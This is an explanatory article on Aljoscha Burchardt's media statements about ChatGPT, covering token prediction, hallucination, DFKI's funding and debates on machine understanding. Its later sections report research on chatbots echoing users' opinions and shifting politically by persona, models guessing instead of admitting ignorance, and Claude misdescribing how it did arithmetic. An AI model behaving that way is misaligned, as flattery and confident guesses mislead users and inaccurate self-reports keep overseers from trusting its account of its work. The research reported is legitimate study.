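# Aljoscha Burchardt on ChatGPT and large language models in German media

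## Who is Aljoscha Burchardt, and where has he spoken about ChatGPT?

Aljoscha Burchardt is a German computational linguist who studies how computers process human language. He works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Berlin. Since ChatGPT appeared, broadcasters, foundations and universities have asked him to explain it and similar systems to general audiences. He also co-hosts an AI podcast for ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters.

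The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Henning Wachsmuth, a computational linguist in Hannover, similarly explained in TRR 318's *How impressively ChatGPT works is still astonishing even to me* that the model has learned from billions of texts which words typically follow one another, and that it uses the text so far as context for what comes next. The model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A hallucination is a fluent but false or invented statement by a language model. Rolf Drechsler, who leads a research department at DFKI, gave two examples in an interview with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*: a recommended book that does not exist and a made-up scientific reference.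 None of these explanations is in Burchardt's own words.

### Career and posts

According to *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*, a profile from the Weizenbaum Institute, Burchardt took his doctorate in computational linguistics at Saarland University and then coordinated a research centre for e-learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In November 2018 he joined a group on "quantification and social regulation" at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin institute for research on the digital society, which now lists him as a former fellow.

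At DFKI he managed the Language Technology Lab and worked on machine translation, especially how to judge its quality. A 2018 speaker profile, Startupnight's *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*, credits him as co-developer of MQM, a framework for measuring translation quality. It also mentions his interest in involving professional translators in the development of translation software. His field is connected to ChatGPT through the transformer, the network design behind the T in "GPT", which first appeared in 2017 in work on machine translation.

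MQM stands for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, and it replaces a reader's overall impression with a count of errors. A reviewer compares the translation with the original, marks each faulty stretch and labels it by type. The types form a tree. Accuracy errors change, add or drop meaning, while fluency errors break the rules of the target language, for instance its grammar or spelling. Other branches cover terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. The reviewer then grades each error by the harm it does. Projects can set their own weights; a common scale charges 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Dividing the total by the length of the text makes long and short translations comparable:

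penalty per 100 words = 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) ÷ number of words

A 200-word text with three minor errors and one major error collects 8 points, or 4 per 100 words.

Suppose one machine translates "Der Zug fährt nicht vor neun ab" as "The train don't leave before nine", with a grammatical slip that most reviewers would mark as minor. Another produces "The train leaves before nine", which is faultless English but means the opposite, so it is at least a major accuracy error. Somebody who sees only the English will prefer the second version, even though it is five times as bad on this scale. Hallucinations mislead in the same way, because they are well written but wrong. A translation reviewer can at least check the original, while someone who asks ChatGPT a question often has only the answer and must look up the facts elsewhere.

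From 2018 to 2020, Burchardt was also an outside expert on the Enquete Commission on AI, a study commission made up of specialists and members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. The commission finished two years before ChatGPT came out, so his work there concerned AI in general. He is also deputy chairman of the Berlin Scientific Society, according to both the 2018 profile and *Aljoscha Burchardt*, a 2025 speaker page from Berlin Science Week.

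The University of Giessen announced a lecture by Burchardt on 20 November 2026, and JLU Gießen's *KI, Gestaltung und Diskurskultur* (2026) gives his posts at DFKI as principal researcher, research fellow and deputy head of the Berlin site. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Aljoscha Burchardt*, an undated staff page, lists him as a research associate in the department for "Structural Changes of the Technosphere". The Giessen announcement mentions only DFKI. He may hold both posts, or the staff page may be out of date.

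### DFKI and its funding

DFKI began in 1988 as a non-profit public-private partnership. It has sites in several German states. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, it has about 960 researchers and administrators, 600 graduate students and more than 560 research projects. The federal research ministry, several states and universities, and a number of technology companies sit on its supervisory board.

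It has no guaranteed basic budget. In its entry in the federal lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DFKI states that its existence and growth depend on winning projects, on the quality of its science and on transferring results to business. The entry itemises 24 public grants for 2024, which add up to roughly €73 million. These were the largest:

| Public funder | Grants in 2024, rounded |
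|---|---|
| Federal Ministry of Education and Research | €26.8 million |
| Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs | €13.6 million |
| European Commission | €9.8 million |
| State of Lower Saxony | €4.1 million |
| Federal Ministry for the Environment | €3.0 million |

DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* puts its total output at €96.2 million in 2024 and €93.8 million in 2025. The two documents use different accounting categories, so the grants can't be read as an exact share of the output, but public money clearly provides most of the institute's funding. The institute also receives money from industry contracts.

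In 2024, DFKI also received between €290,001 and €300,000 from Intel and between €250,001 and €260,000 from Google, both for basic research on AI. The two gifts made up less than 1 per cent of DFKI's output that year. Companies' ownership of DFKI may matter more than their gifts. RICAIP's *DFKI*, an undated description by a centre for industrial research, lists BMW, Volkswagen, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, Intel and Google among the shareholders and says that their presence determines the focus of the research. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google makes a competing chatbot. A shareholder list in an old DFKI newsletter begins with Accenture, Airbus and BMW. Neither list establishes who holds shares in 2026.

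Burchardt speaks as a senior employee of DFKI, an institute that depends on AI projects and would shrink if ministries and companies lost interest in the technology. Its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, openly makes the commercial case in DFKI's magazine *KI als Transformator*, citing the federal government's aim for AI to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030 and recommending DFKI to companies as a partner. A DFKI employee therefore has a reason to present AI as useful, and as something that Germany and Europe can still shape.

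The same interest does not obviously favour ChatGPT, which is an American product. An institute that seeks money for European research might gain from pointing out the chatbot's faults, so Burchardt's warnings about it do not count as statements against his employer's interest.

There is also some evidence of Burchardt's independence. DFKI says in the lobby register that it wants to put "trustworthy" AI from Germany and Europe at the front of international competition. Burchardt questioned that term in June 2026, according to *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), an episode summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning. He is also not one of the seven people DFKI names in the register as its lobbyists. The funding is a reason to check his claims about usefulness and about Europe with particular care, but it isn't evidence that any of them is wrong.

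### The podcast "KI – und jetzt?"

Burchardt speaks most regularly on a podcast whose title means "AI – and now?", which he co-hosts with the ARD journalist Nadia Kailouli. It started in 2023. His employer, DFKI, produces it with rbb, the public broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg.

Each episode starts from a concrete case and brings in a guest who studies AI or works with it. A regular item called "What the KI?!" collects absurd or entertaining uses of the technology. In My Podcast Data's *KI – und jetzt?*, a third-party copy of the feed, ten episodes appear with descriptions, dated from 16 November 2023 to 21 March 2024. They last between 23 and 34 minutes. The subjects are varied:

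- forged images and disinformation, with Moritz Demmig of the research alliance News-Polygraph
- software that searches seized data for depictions of child abuse, with Lajla Fetic of the Bertelsmann Foundation
- a painting robot and the shortage of skilled workers, with the employment lawyer Inka Knappertsbusch
- underwater cameras that count sea trout, with Oliver Zielinski
- a photograph made with AI that won a competition, with Boris Eldagsen, who entered it and then refused the prize
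- AI in psychotherapy, with Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology in Hamburg

None of the ten episodes is about ChatGPT itself. Chatbots come up in the episode on psychotherapy, but most of the cases concern specialised systems that sort images or measurements, such as a program that helps bakeries plan production and another that inspects metal and plastic surfaces. A regular listener would have heard about ChatGPT as one kind of AI among many. Martin Ruskowski, the guest for the episode on factory inspection, heads a research department at DFKI.

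The descriptions also limit what can be attributed to Burchardt, because they give the questions and sometimes a guest's opinion, but hardly ever his. In the episode on disinformation, Demmig calls the contest between forgery and detection a game of cat and mouse. In the one on child abuse material, Fetic thinks too many questions about the tool remain open. Burchardt's contribution to that description is a recommendation of Isabella Hermann's introduction to science fiction.

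The programme probably still runs, in a changed form. DFKI has announced a new season, without a visible date, in which the Saarland broadcaster SR joins rbb and DFKI. My Podcast Data counted 62 episodes in total as of June 2026, far too few for the weekly schedule the podcast advertises, so there must have been long breaks. The podcast rose from 14th in Apple's German technology chart on 13 June to first on 15 June and was still first on 18 June, which would fit the release of new episodes. MCML still called Burchardt the podcast's host that month. It is unclear whether Kailouli has stayed on.

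### Other appearances since late 2022

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Burchardt gave an interview to DW News, the television news service of Germany's international broadcaster, about whether the chatbot would replace human jobs. Digital Rosh's *Could ChatGPT Chatbot Replace Human Jobs?*, a third-party summary of the broadcast, is undated but mentions Microsoft's intention to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft announced a new multi-billion-dollar investment on 23 January 2023, which suggests the interview took place that month. The summary includes the interviewer's questions but none of Burchardt's answers, so it is not evidence of his views on jobs.

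He explained the chatbot at more length in *ChatGPT – briefly explained*, a series of short German videos for KI-Campus (AI Campus), a German online learning platform. The videos, also undated, cover what ChatGPT is and how it affects people's lives. Their open licence lets others reuse and adapt them, so teachers can use them in their own courses.

The dated material from 2024 onwards is more varied. Burchardt (2024) is a set of slides for a talk on 13 May 2024, written in his own words but with very little text. It introduces AI systems by contrasting skills that people pick up, such as swimming or a first language, with things they learn by explicit rules, such as arithmetic. The Giessen lecture of November 2026 was to begin with a similar comparison of human and machine learning.

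In 2025 the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, interviewed him for *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a report on three years of the chatbot. Burchardt, who had earlier explained how ChatGPT works, now also assessed the sustainability of language models, meaning the energy, water and raw materials they consume. The foundation interviewed Imanol Schlag about the technology and Britta Matthes about employment.

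His two most recent appearances, both from 2026, go further in that direction. On the Digdeep podcast, he, Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn discussed whether Europe still has anything to say about AI. He was also to speak at Giessen in the university president's public lecture series, on how society should develop, regulate and use AI.

The following record is partial. It contains no interviews with newspapers or the national radio stations Deutschlandfunk and Deutschlandfunk Kultur, and no rbb broadcasts except the podcast.

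| Date | Outlet | Format | Subject | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably January 2023 | DW News | Television interview | ChatGPT and jobs | Summary by Digital Rosh |
| Undated | KI-Campus | Video series | What ChatGPT is and how it affects daily life | Series page by AI Campus |
| From 2023 | rbb and DFKI, later also SR | Podcast | Uses of AI, one case per episode | Episode descriptions at My Podcast Data |
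| 13 May 2024 | Conference | Talk | How AI systems work | Slides by Burchardt |
| 2025 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation | Published interview | Environmental footprint of language models | Introduction by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| 2025 | Berlin Science Week | Festival appearance | Not specified | Speaker page by Berlin Science Week |
| June 2026 | Digdeep | Podcast interview | Europe's role in AI | Summary by MCML |
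| 30 November 2026 | University of Giessen | Public lecture | Opportunities and risks of AI for society | Advance notice by JLU Gießen |

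## How does he explain what ChatGPT does and why it makes things up?

Burchardt explains ChatGPT as a machine that predicts the next word, adds it to the text and then predicts again. He tells this as a story in *Das Märchen von den magischen Stiften* ("The fairy tale of the magic pens"), a column for a German magazine on higher education (Burchardt, 2025). In the story, a wizard brings an overworked university two pens that can predict the next word in any context.

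When somebody writes "Rot-red, Fahrrad-bike, Vorsteuerabzugsberechtigung-", one pen continues with "right to deduct input tax". It has learned to translate, although it only continues a list. Somebody else gives it the first two hundred pages of an unfinished book, which stop partway through a sentence about the probable cause of climate change. The pen writes "durch", then "den", then "Menschen" ("by humans"). Each new word becomes part of the context for the next one, until there is a whole book. The pens turn out to be the wizard's apprentices, Hans and Grete, who had studied almost the entire internet and learned to guess which word fits next.

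The pens also make frequent mistakes, and some are hard to spot because the pens always write in a learned tone. Burchardt had used a similar comparison before. Mimikama's *Warum dich die KI so gerne anlügt*, an undated article on a fact-checking site, reports second-hand that he told the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that ChatGPT sometimes answers like a "precocious child", confidently and convincingly but often wrongly. In *Wird die Maschine Mensch?*, a feature in the Austrian newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten, Riebler (2023) quotes him calling the machine "altklug", the German word for a child who talks like a know-all adult. He adds that much of what it produces is right, but that it comes out as a lecture, without empathy.

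Burchardt says in the Austrian interview that this tone shows that a machine wrote the text, and in the column that it hides the machine's mistakes. The second point is more useful because a reader who recognises a chatbot's style still doesn't know which of its sentences are false.

The column explains why errors are hard to spot, but not why a machine that predicts words makes them. Explaining that requires describing the prediction in more detail than a fairy tale allows.

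### From text to the next token

Computer scientists gave the same basic account as Burchardt in more formal terms. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Technische Aspekte*, a set of slides for a talk in Mainz, defines a language model as something that assigns a probability to every sequence of words. By the ordinary rules of probability, such a sequence breaks down into single steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

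The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it, and Hildebrandt calls this the methodological core of ChatGPT.

Before the model can calculate anything, software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, as MUC.DAI explains in *ChatGPT* (2023). A common word like "durch" may be a single token, while "Vorsteuerabzugsberechtigung" will probably break into several. Splitting words this way lets a model handle words that appeared rarely or never in its training data.

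The network then represents each token as a long list of numbers and adjusts them, layer by layer, based on the tokens before it. The German word "Bank", which can mean a bank or a bench, ends up with different numbers after a sentence about money than after one about a park. The network uses the adjusted numbers to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more.

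A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

Suppose that only three tokens could follow Burchardt's broken-off sentence about climate change, with the invented scores 4, 2 and 1:

| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| durch | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| von | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
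| mit | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding. The software draws one token at random according to these odds, so "durch" comes up about five times in six. It appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

The random draw is one reason why the same question can get different answers. Developers can make the draw more or less predictable by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before they apply softmax. In the example, the probability of "durch" rises to 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63 per cent at 2. Burchardt's 2024 slides define AI systems partly by "a certain freedom" in how they solve a task, and list ChatGPT alongside satnavs and spelling correction. The random draw gives a chatbot some of that freedom each time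 it picks a token.

A low temperature makes answers more consistent but doesn't make them true. If a false date has the highest score, the model will give that date every time.

### How training sets the scores

The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The model behind the original ChatGPT had 175 billion of them and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, according to *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023), a background paper from the Bundestag's technology assessment office.

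The first stage, pretraining, is the guessing game that Hans and Grete learned. The network sees a passage from a real text and predicts the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually follows. In the example, the penalty is 0.17 if the real text continues with "durch" and 2.17 if it continues with "von". The program slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. In the Austrian interview, Burchardt similarly said that people write the algorithms that train the system, but that its abilities are "partly emergent", meaning that they arise from the model with some autonomy.

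A network that has only been pretrained is bad at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, as a list on a web page would. Beckstein (2023), a lecture at Jena, therefore sums up ChatGPT as "GPT + Finetuning". During fine-tuning, people write example answers and rate the system's attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Burchardt's fairy tale leaves out this stage to stay short, but fine-tuning helps explain why chatbots bluff and why they agree with their users.

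Burchardt also worried early on about training data. In the 2023 feature he said that synthetic text was littering the web and that the next generation of systems would train on this rubbish, and he expected an intellectual downward spiral. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) later produced such a decline experimentally in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When they trained each model only on its predecessor's output, rare content disappeared first and quality then fell. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human data. Burchardt's worry was therefore sound for careless training, but developers can filter their data and keep human text. They still have an incentive to use synthetic text. Burchardt told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung in 2025 that the big providers were already saying they were running out of training data.

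### Why a missing fact becomes an invented one

Softmax always distributes 100 per cent of the probability among the available tokens, even when none of them fits. A model can write "I don't know", but only if training has made those tokens likely in that situation.

If someone asks for the birthday of an obscure local politician, the model gives high scores to tokens for days and months, because in its training data "She was born on" is nearly always followed by a date. If that data contained nothing useful about this woman, no particular date stands out, and the probability spreads over the calendar. The model still has to pick one, so it might produce "14 March", which has about one chance in 365 of being right. The sentence is fluent because the model has learned how such answers are worded, even though it has learned almost nothing about her birthday.

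This fits Burchardt's comparison of ChatGPT to a precocious child. The same calculation produces true and false statements, so the wording doesn't become more hesitant when ChatGPT lacks the relevant knowledge. Albrecht adds that people tend to accept a machine's results uncritically.

Mimikama offers another cause, which it doesn't attribute to Burchardt. People often add background knowledge when they write, even if nobody asked for it. A model trained on their texts learns to go beyond what the question contains, but may lack the knowledge to do so correctly.

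Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, worked this out mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They also used the birthday example, asking a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their first argument concerns pretraining. A model that produces only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Some facts can't be recognized this way because they follow no pattern. A person's name and job don't reveal their birthday, for example. They conclude that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at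 least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true, so cleaner data alone can't solve the problem.

### How tests reward guessing

The paper's second argument is about what happens after pretraining. Fine-tuning could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. But developers compare their models on standard tests, and most of these give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 60 if it answered "I don't know" to the other 40, but 64 on average if it guessed. Guessing would make it look like the better model, although it would also give 36 false answers on average.

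Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should deduct points for errors and announce the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. With a probability p of being right, the average result of answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent confident. Under these rules, the model that guesses every time drops to −44 points, while the cautious one stays at 60. The authors want this scoring in the main tests that everybody reports. They think a separate test for hallucination would do little if all the others still rewarded uncertain guesses.

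The argument explains an incentive but doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from test scores. Other pressures have a similar effect, since customers may also prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. OpenAI researchers also had some reason to like an explanation that puts much of the blame on the whole industry's tests, though the arithmetic is correct regardless of who presents it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. No model can give every birthday correctly, but whether it invents the missing ones depends largely on its training. By contrast, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, in its own text rather than in Burchardt's interview, makes the common claim that hallucinations are inherent to language models because these work with probabilities, though it grants that newer applications are better at indicating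 gaps in their information.

### How to measure guessing

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" based on its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it guessed instead of declining. A model can therefore have a high rate even if most of its answers are true. One that gets 90 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 6 and declines 4 has a rate of 60 per cent, though only 6 of its 100 responses are false. Another that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 48 has a rate of just 20 per cent, but gives twice as many false answers. How often users get a false answer also depends on how much the model knows, what they ask and whether it can look things up.

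### Search, tools and checkable tasks

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it answered from its parameters alone. Today's systems can search the web first and add the pages they find to the context, which the network then uses to predict the answer. If one of those pages contains the local politician's date of birth, the tokens for that date get a high score and the others get low ones. Searching can also introduce new errors, for instance when it finds a different person with the same name or the model misreads a page.

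Tools work in a similar way. The model produces tokens that form a command, such as a calculation or a piece of program code. Other software runs it and adds the result to the context. For a long multiplication, the model then only has to copy the result. Burchardt's column reflects this development when the university promotes its pens to "agents", which place orders and plan laboratory tests on their own while the staff check them less and less.

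Developers have also added training that departs further from the guessing game. They give the model tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model writes many complete attempts, often with long intermediate steps. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to correct solutions.

Current language models still calculate probabilities and pick one token at a time, so Burchardt's magic pens remain a fair picture of the output. But accounts from 2023 need correcting on what those probabilities mean. Mimikama, for example, wrote that language models can "only" model word sequences statistically, and that the accuracy of a text depends on how often a word sequence occurs in the training data. After training on checkable tasks, a high probability can also mean that a step tends to lead to a correct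 solution, not only that people often write it next. This does not settle whether such prediction can amount to understanding.

Checkable tasks help least where nobody can write a program to check the answers. However well a model calculates, it cannot work out a birthday that appears in no accessible source, so the best possible answer is that the date is unknown.

### Answers that echo the user

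In the 2023 newspaper feature, Burchardt also warned that AI could increasingly confine people to bubbles. DFKI's language technology group lists him as co-author of two later papers on chatbots as echo chambers, in which people hear their own opinions repeated.

This may happen because a user's opinion is part of the context, so it affects the scores of all the tokens that follow. Fine-tuning can strengthen the effect if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

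For *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots statements of opinion and labelled each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. All five tended to agree, some more strongly than others. Agreement alone doesn't prove a fault, because the user may be right.

In *German Voter Personas can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (2024), Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave chatbots German-language biographies of politicians and voters and examined how these affected the political answers. The answers shifted towards the views associated with each biography, and personas from the far-right party AfD had a particularly strong influence. Unlike earlier studies, this one found no tendency for larger models to be more compliant.

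The shift is hard to defend as a response to better arguments, because a political question doesn't change with the biography of the person who asks it. Both papers date from 2024 and examined what the chatbots wrote. They did not test whether reading such answers changes people's opinions, the danger Burchardt had described.

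## Does he think language models understand anything, and has his answer held up?

Burchardt gave his fullest answer in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. He said that machines can act intelligently but don't know what they are doing, and that he had no idea how they ever would. He has said little about understanding since, and there is no record of him taking the claim back. The claim is now badly out of date as a description of what machines can do. Whether they understand in some deeper sense depends on what "understand" means.

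### The 2017 interview

The interviewer, Julia Ebert, was also affiliated with DFKI. The interview went online in April 2018, but Ebert (2018) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz verstehen* that it first appeared in the 2017 volume of *encore*, a magazine on internet research.

In the English version, Ebert (2018), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, Burchardt says he would be tempted to call a machine intelligent only if several abilities came together, among them understanding language, being aware of its surroundings, planning and learning. He then gives examples of what was missing:

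- A translation system doesn't "know" why it should choose a particular word. It simply does so.
- A program that labels pictures can recognise a flower or a car, but can't say what the flower smells like or what the car costs.
- A self-driving car brakes for an obstacle, whether it is a child or a plastic bag, and doesn't know why it has to brake.
- A child who has seen three dogs has understood the concept, and nobody knows how to teach machines with the same ease.

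He called the gap between such systems and the common sense of a four-year-old "really big". Burchardt didn't set this out as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed as one:

1. People who know something can give reasons for it, connect it with other things they know, and learn it from a few examples.
2. Machines do none of this. They link inputs to outputs using patterns in large amounts of data.
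3. Therefore a machine can perform a task well without knowing, in the human way, what it is doing.

The second premise describes the machines of 2017, so better machines could make it false. The conclusion also doesn't rule out machines that know things. Burchardt said he had "not the faintest idea" how to get there, which is weaker than saying nobody ever will.

He was firmer about creativity. He was convinced that machines cannot be creative in the same way as artists, because creating a new metaphor, style or image depends on knowing cultural habits and expectations. He added that humour doesn't even work across cultures. But in the same answer he said that machines learn from people's articles and Wikipedia entries, which contain a great deal of cultural knowledge. His argument therefore counts against a machine that lacks this knowledge, but leaves open how much of it a machine could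 learn by reading.

### What he has said since ChatGPT

His slides from May 2024, *KI, ML, LLM*, come closest to a newer answer. Burchardt (2024) defines AI systems partly as systems that "seem" intelligent, which leaves open whether they are. He also describes language technology as shallow processing at the surface of words, with very little knowledge of the world. He calls this description a rough sketch, and it covers databases and keyword methods as well as neural networks, so it isn't a judgment about ChatGPT in particular.

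In the slides, Burchardt advises against saying that ChatGPT has made a mistake unless its text is implausible. On this view, its job is to write plausible text, and somebody else has to check whether the text is true. However, on another slide he presents "multimodal context understanding", the joint processing of pictures and text, as the future. He was evidently willing to use the word "understanding" for a technical function.

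One slide appears to contradict the 2017 interview by stating that a human being is a highly complex biochemical algorithm and that humans and machines do not differ fundamentally. The picture beside this statement comes from an online shop, as does the one beside a long closing quotation about human and algorithmic error. So Burchardt was probably presenting a book's thesis for discussion, and the slide is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

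His texts from 2025 don't address the question directly. He told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that if people get used to ChatGPT picking out the contentious points in any document, eventually nobody will be able to do it themselves. That worry makes sense only if the chatbot does this demanding reading task fairly well. His fairy tale about the magic pens is no clearer, because the two apprentices behind the pens are people and would presumably understand the words they guess.

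The podcast episode of 11 January 2024, whose title translates as "Prompting vs. genius?", dealt with creativity. The guest was the photographer Boris Eldagsen, whose AI-made picture won a competition. According to the description at My Podcast Data, Burchardt, Kailouli and Eldagsen discussed what makes something art, who counts as its author, whether art needs copyright and why the jury didn't notice how the picture was made. The description doesn't give Burchardt's answers. The prize shows that a picture made with AI can satisfy a jury, but Eldagsen had the idea and entered the result, so it doesn't show that a machine was creative by itself.

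Four months later, Burchardt recommended ChatGPT as a "muse" for people facing a blank page. That fits his earlier view, since a muse gives ideas to an artist. The slides also contain a poem about an office workshop, which a chatbot wrote when asked to imitate Heinz Erhardt, a German comic poet famous for his wordplay. The poem rhymes "weit" with "soweit" and, less successfully, "fern" with "spür'n", but the part on the slide has no real pun. Although this is one sample from an early system, it illustrates what Burchardt had said about humour.

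His doubts about understanding were common among linguists. Slides from the Universität Konstanz include praise for ChatGPT's technical achievements but list its lack of any real understanding of language among its problems. In an interview by Nickl and Stöcklin in *Us and ChatGPT*, the Zurich linguist Noah Bubenhofer calls ChatGPT overrated as artificial intelligence and underrated as a language model.

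### Three meanings of "understand"

Burchardt's examples from 2017 run together at least three kinds of understanding, and different evidence bears on each.

| Meaning | What would count as evidence | Example from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Good answers to new and varied questions | The common sense of a four-year-old |
| Internal representation | Parts of the network that stand for things and help to produce the answer | Knowing why a word is the right translation |
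| Experience | No agreed test exists | The smell of a flower |

A current chatbot can identify a flower in a photograph and describe its scent, and with a web search it can find the price of a car. Burchardt's examples are therefore out of date as claims about what chatbots can do. But the chatbot describes the scent from what people have written about it, so a correct description doesn't show that the system has ever experienced a smell.

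The three dogs also raise the question of how much material learning takes. A chatbot can now write sensible new sentences with an invented word after seeing two or three examples of its use, but only after enormous preparation. The model behind the original ChatGPT trained on 300 billion pieces of text, while Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put a child's exposure at less than 100 million words by the age of 13. The model's total is roughly 3,000 times larger. Children also see, touch and hear the world, so the two amounts aren't fully comparable, but Burchardt's point about the efficiency of human learning still stands.

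### Can text alone teach meaning?

Burchardt's slides include a simple example of what a machine can learn from text. It counts how often two words occur in four documents, which gives "Maus" (mouse) the list [2, 3, 3, 0] and "Katze" (cat) the list [0, 4, 1, 4]. A common way to compare such lists, which the slides don't spell out, is to multiply them entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the lengths of both lists:

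similarity = (2×0 + 3×4 + 3×1 + 0×4) ÷ (√22 × √33) ≈ 0.56

A value of 1 would mean that the words are spread over the documents in the same proportions, and 0 that they never appear in the same document. Neural networks use much richer lists, but they too give similar numbers to words that occur in similar surroundings. The computer can therefore connect cats with mice without any experience of either animal.

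Other slides place "language" on one side and "world" on the other, and connect them with the phrases "red elephant", "small elephant" and "alleged elephant". Linguists usually explain that a red elephant is both red and an elephant, a small elephant is small only for an elephant, and an alleged elephant may not be an elephant at all. The phrases have the same grammatical form but refer to things in the world in different ways.

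The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that text alone cannot supply this connection. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intention. What speakers intend to communicate usually concerns something outside language.

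They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to build a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. Its earlier replies seemed to make sense because A read meaning into them.

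This argument supports Burchardt's view better than his own examples did, because it doesn't depend on how good any particular machine is. However good the octopus is at patterns, it never has access to what the words are about. A year later Bender and other colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, and the University of Stuttgart's *Interdisciplinary perspective advances AI* (2023) applied it to ChatGPT. According to the same page, the chatbot's answers also reveal something about how the human mind constructs knowledge.

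The argument has two weak points when applied to current systems. First, its octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot has learned from countless descriptions of bears, sticks and improvised weapons, and would give A usable advice. Bender and Koller could reply that this is still only performance. The second is harder to answer, because their claim concerns systems trained on linguistic form alone, and many current models also learn from images or from programs that actually run. Bender and Koller accept that such data could provide a link to meaning, but it is disputed whether a photograph of a bear is enough.

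### What researchers found inside a model

The strongest reply comes from studying how a model reaches its answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute network to imitate the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using components that people can interpret more easily. They traced how these components influenced one another, then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

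When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". Before it did, a component for Texas became active, although the question didn't mention Texas. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step and hadn't merely memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

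They found planning in rhymes as well. After a first line that ended with "grab it", the model activated "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It still produced one token at a time, but it selected the earlier words to suit a later one.

In another experiment, which is directly relevant to Burchardt's translation example, the researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal machinery handled the ideas of smallness and opposition in all three languages, while other parts supplied the word in the right language. So a model's choice of word can depend partly on a representation that the languages share, and in that limited sense there is a reason for the choice inside the machine.

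A model's own account of that reason can be wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of components estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the calculation, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not what had happened inside the model. Burchardt had hoped in 2017 that the next generation of machines would make it possible to retrace how they reach their conclusions. Anthropic's researchers partly managed this by examining the model from outside, rather than through its own explanation.

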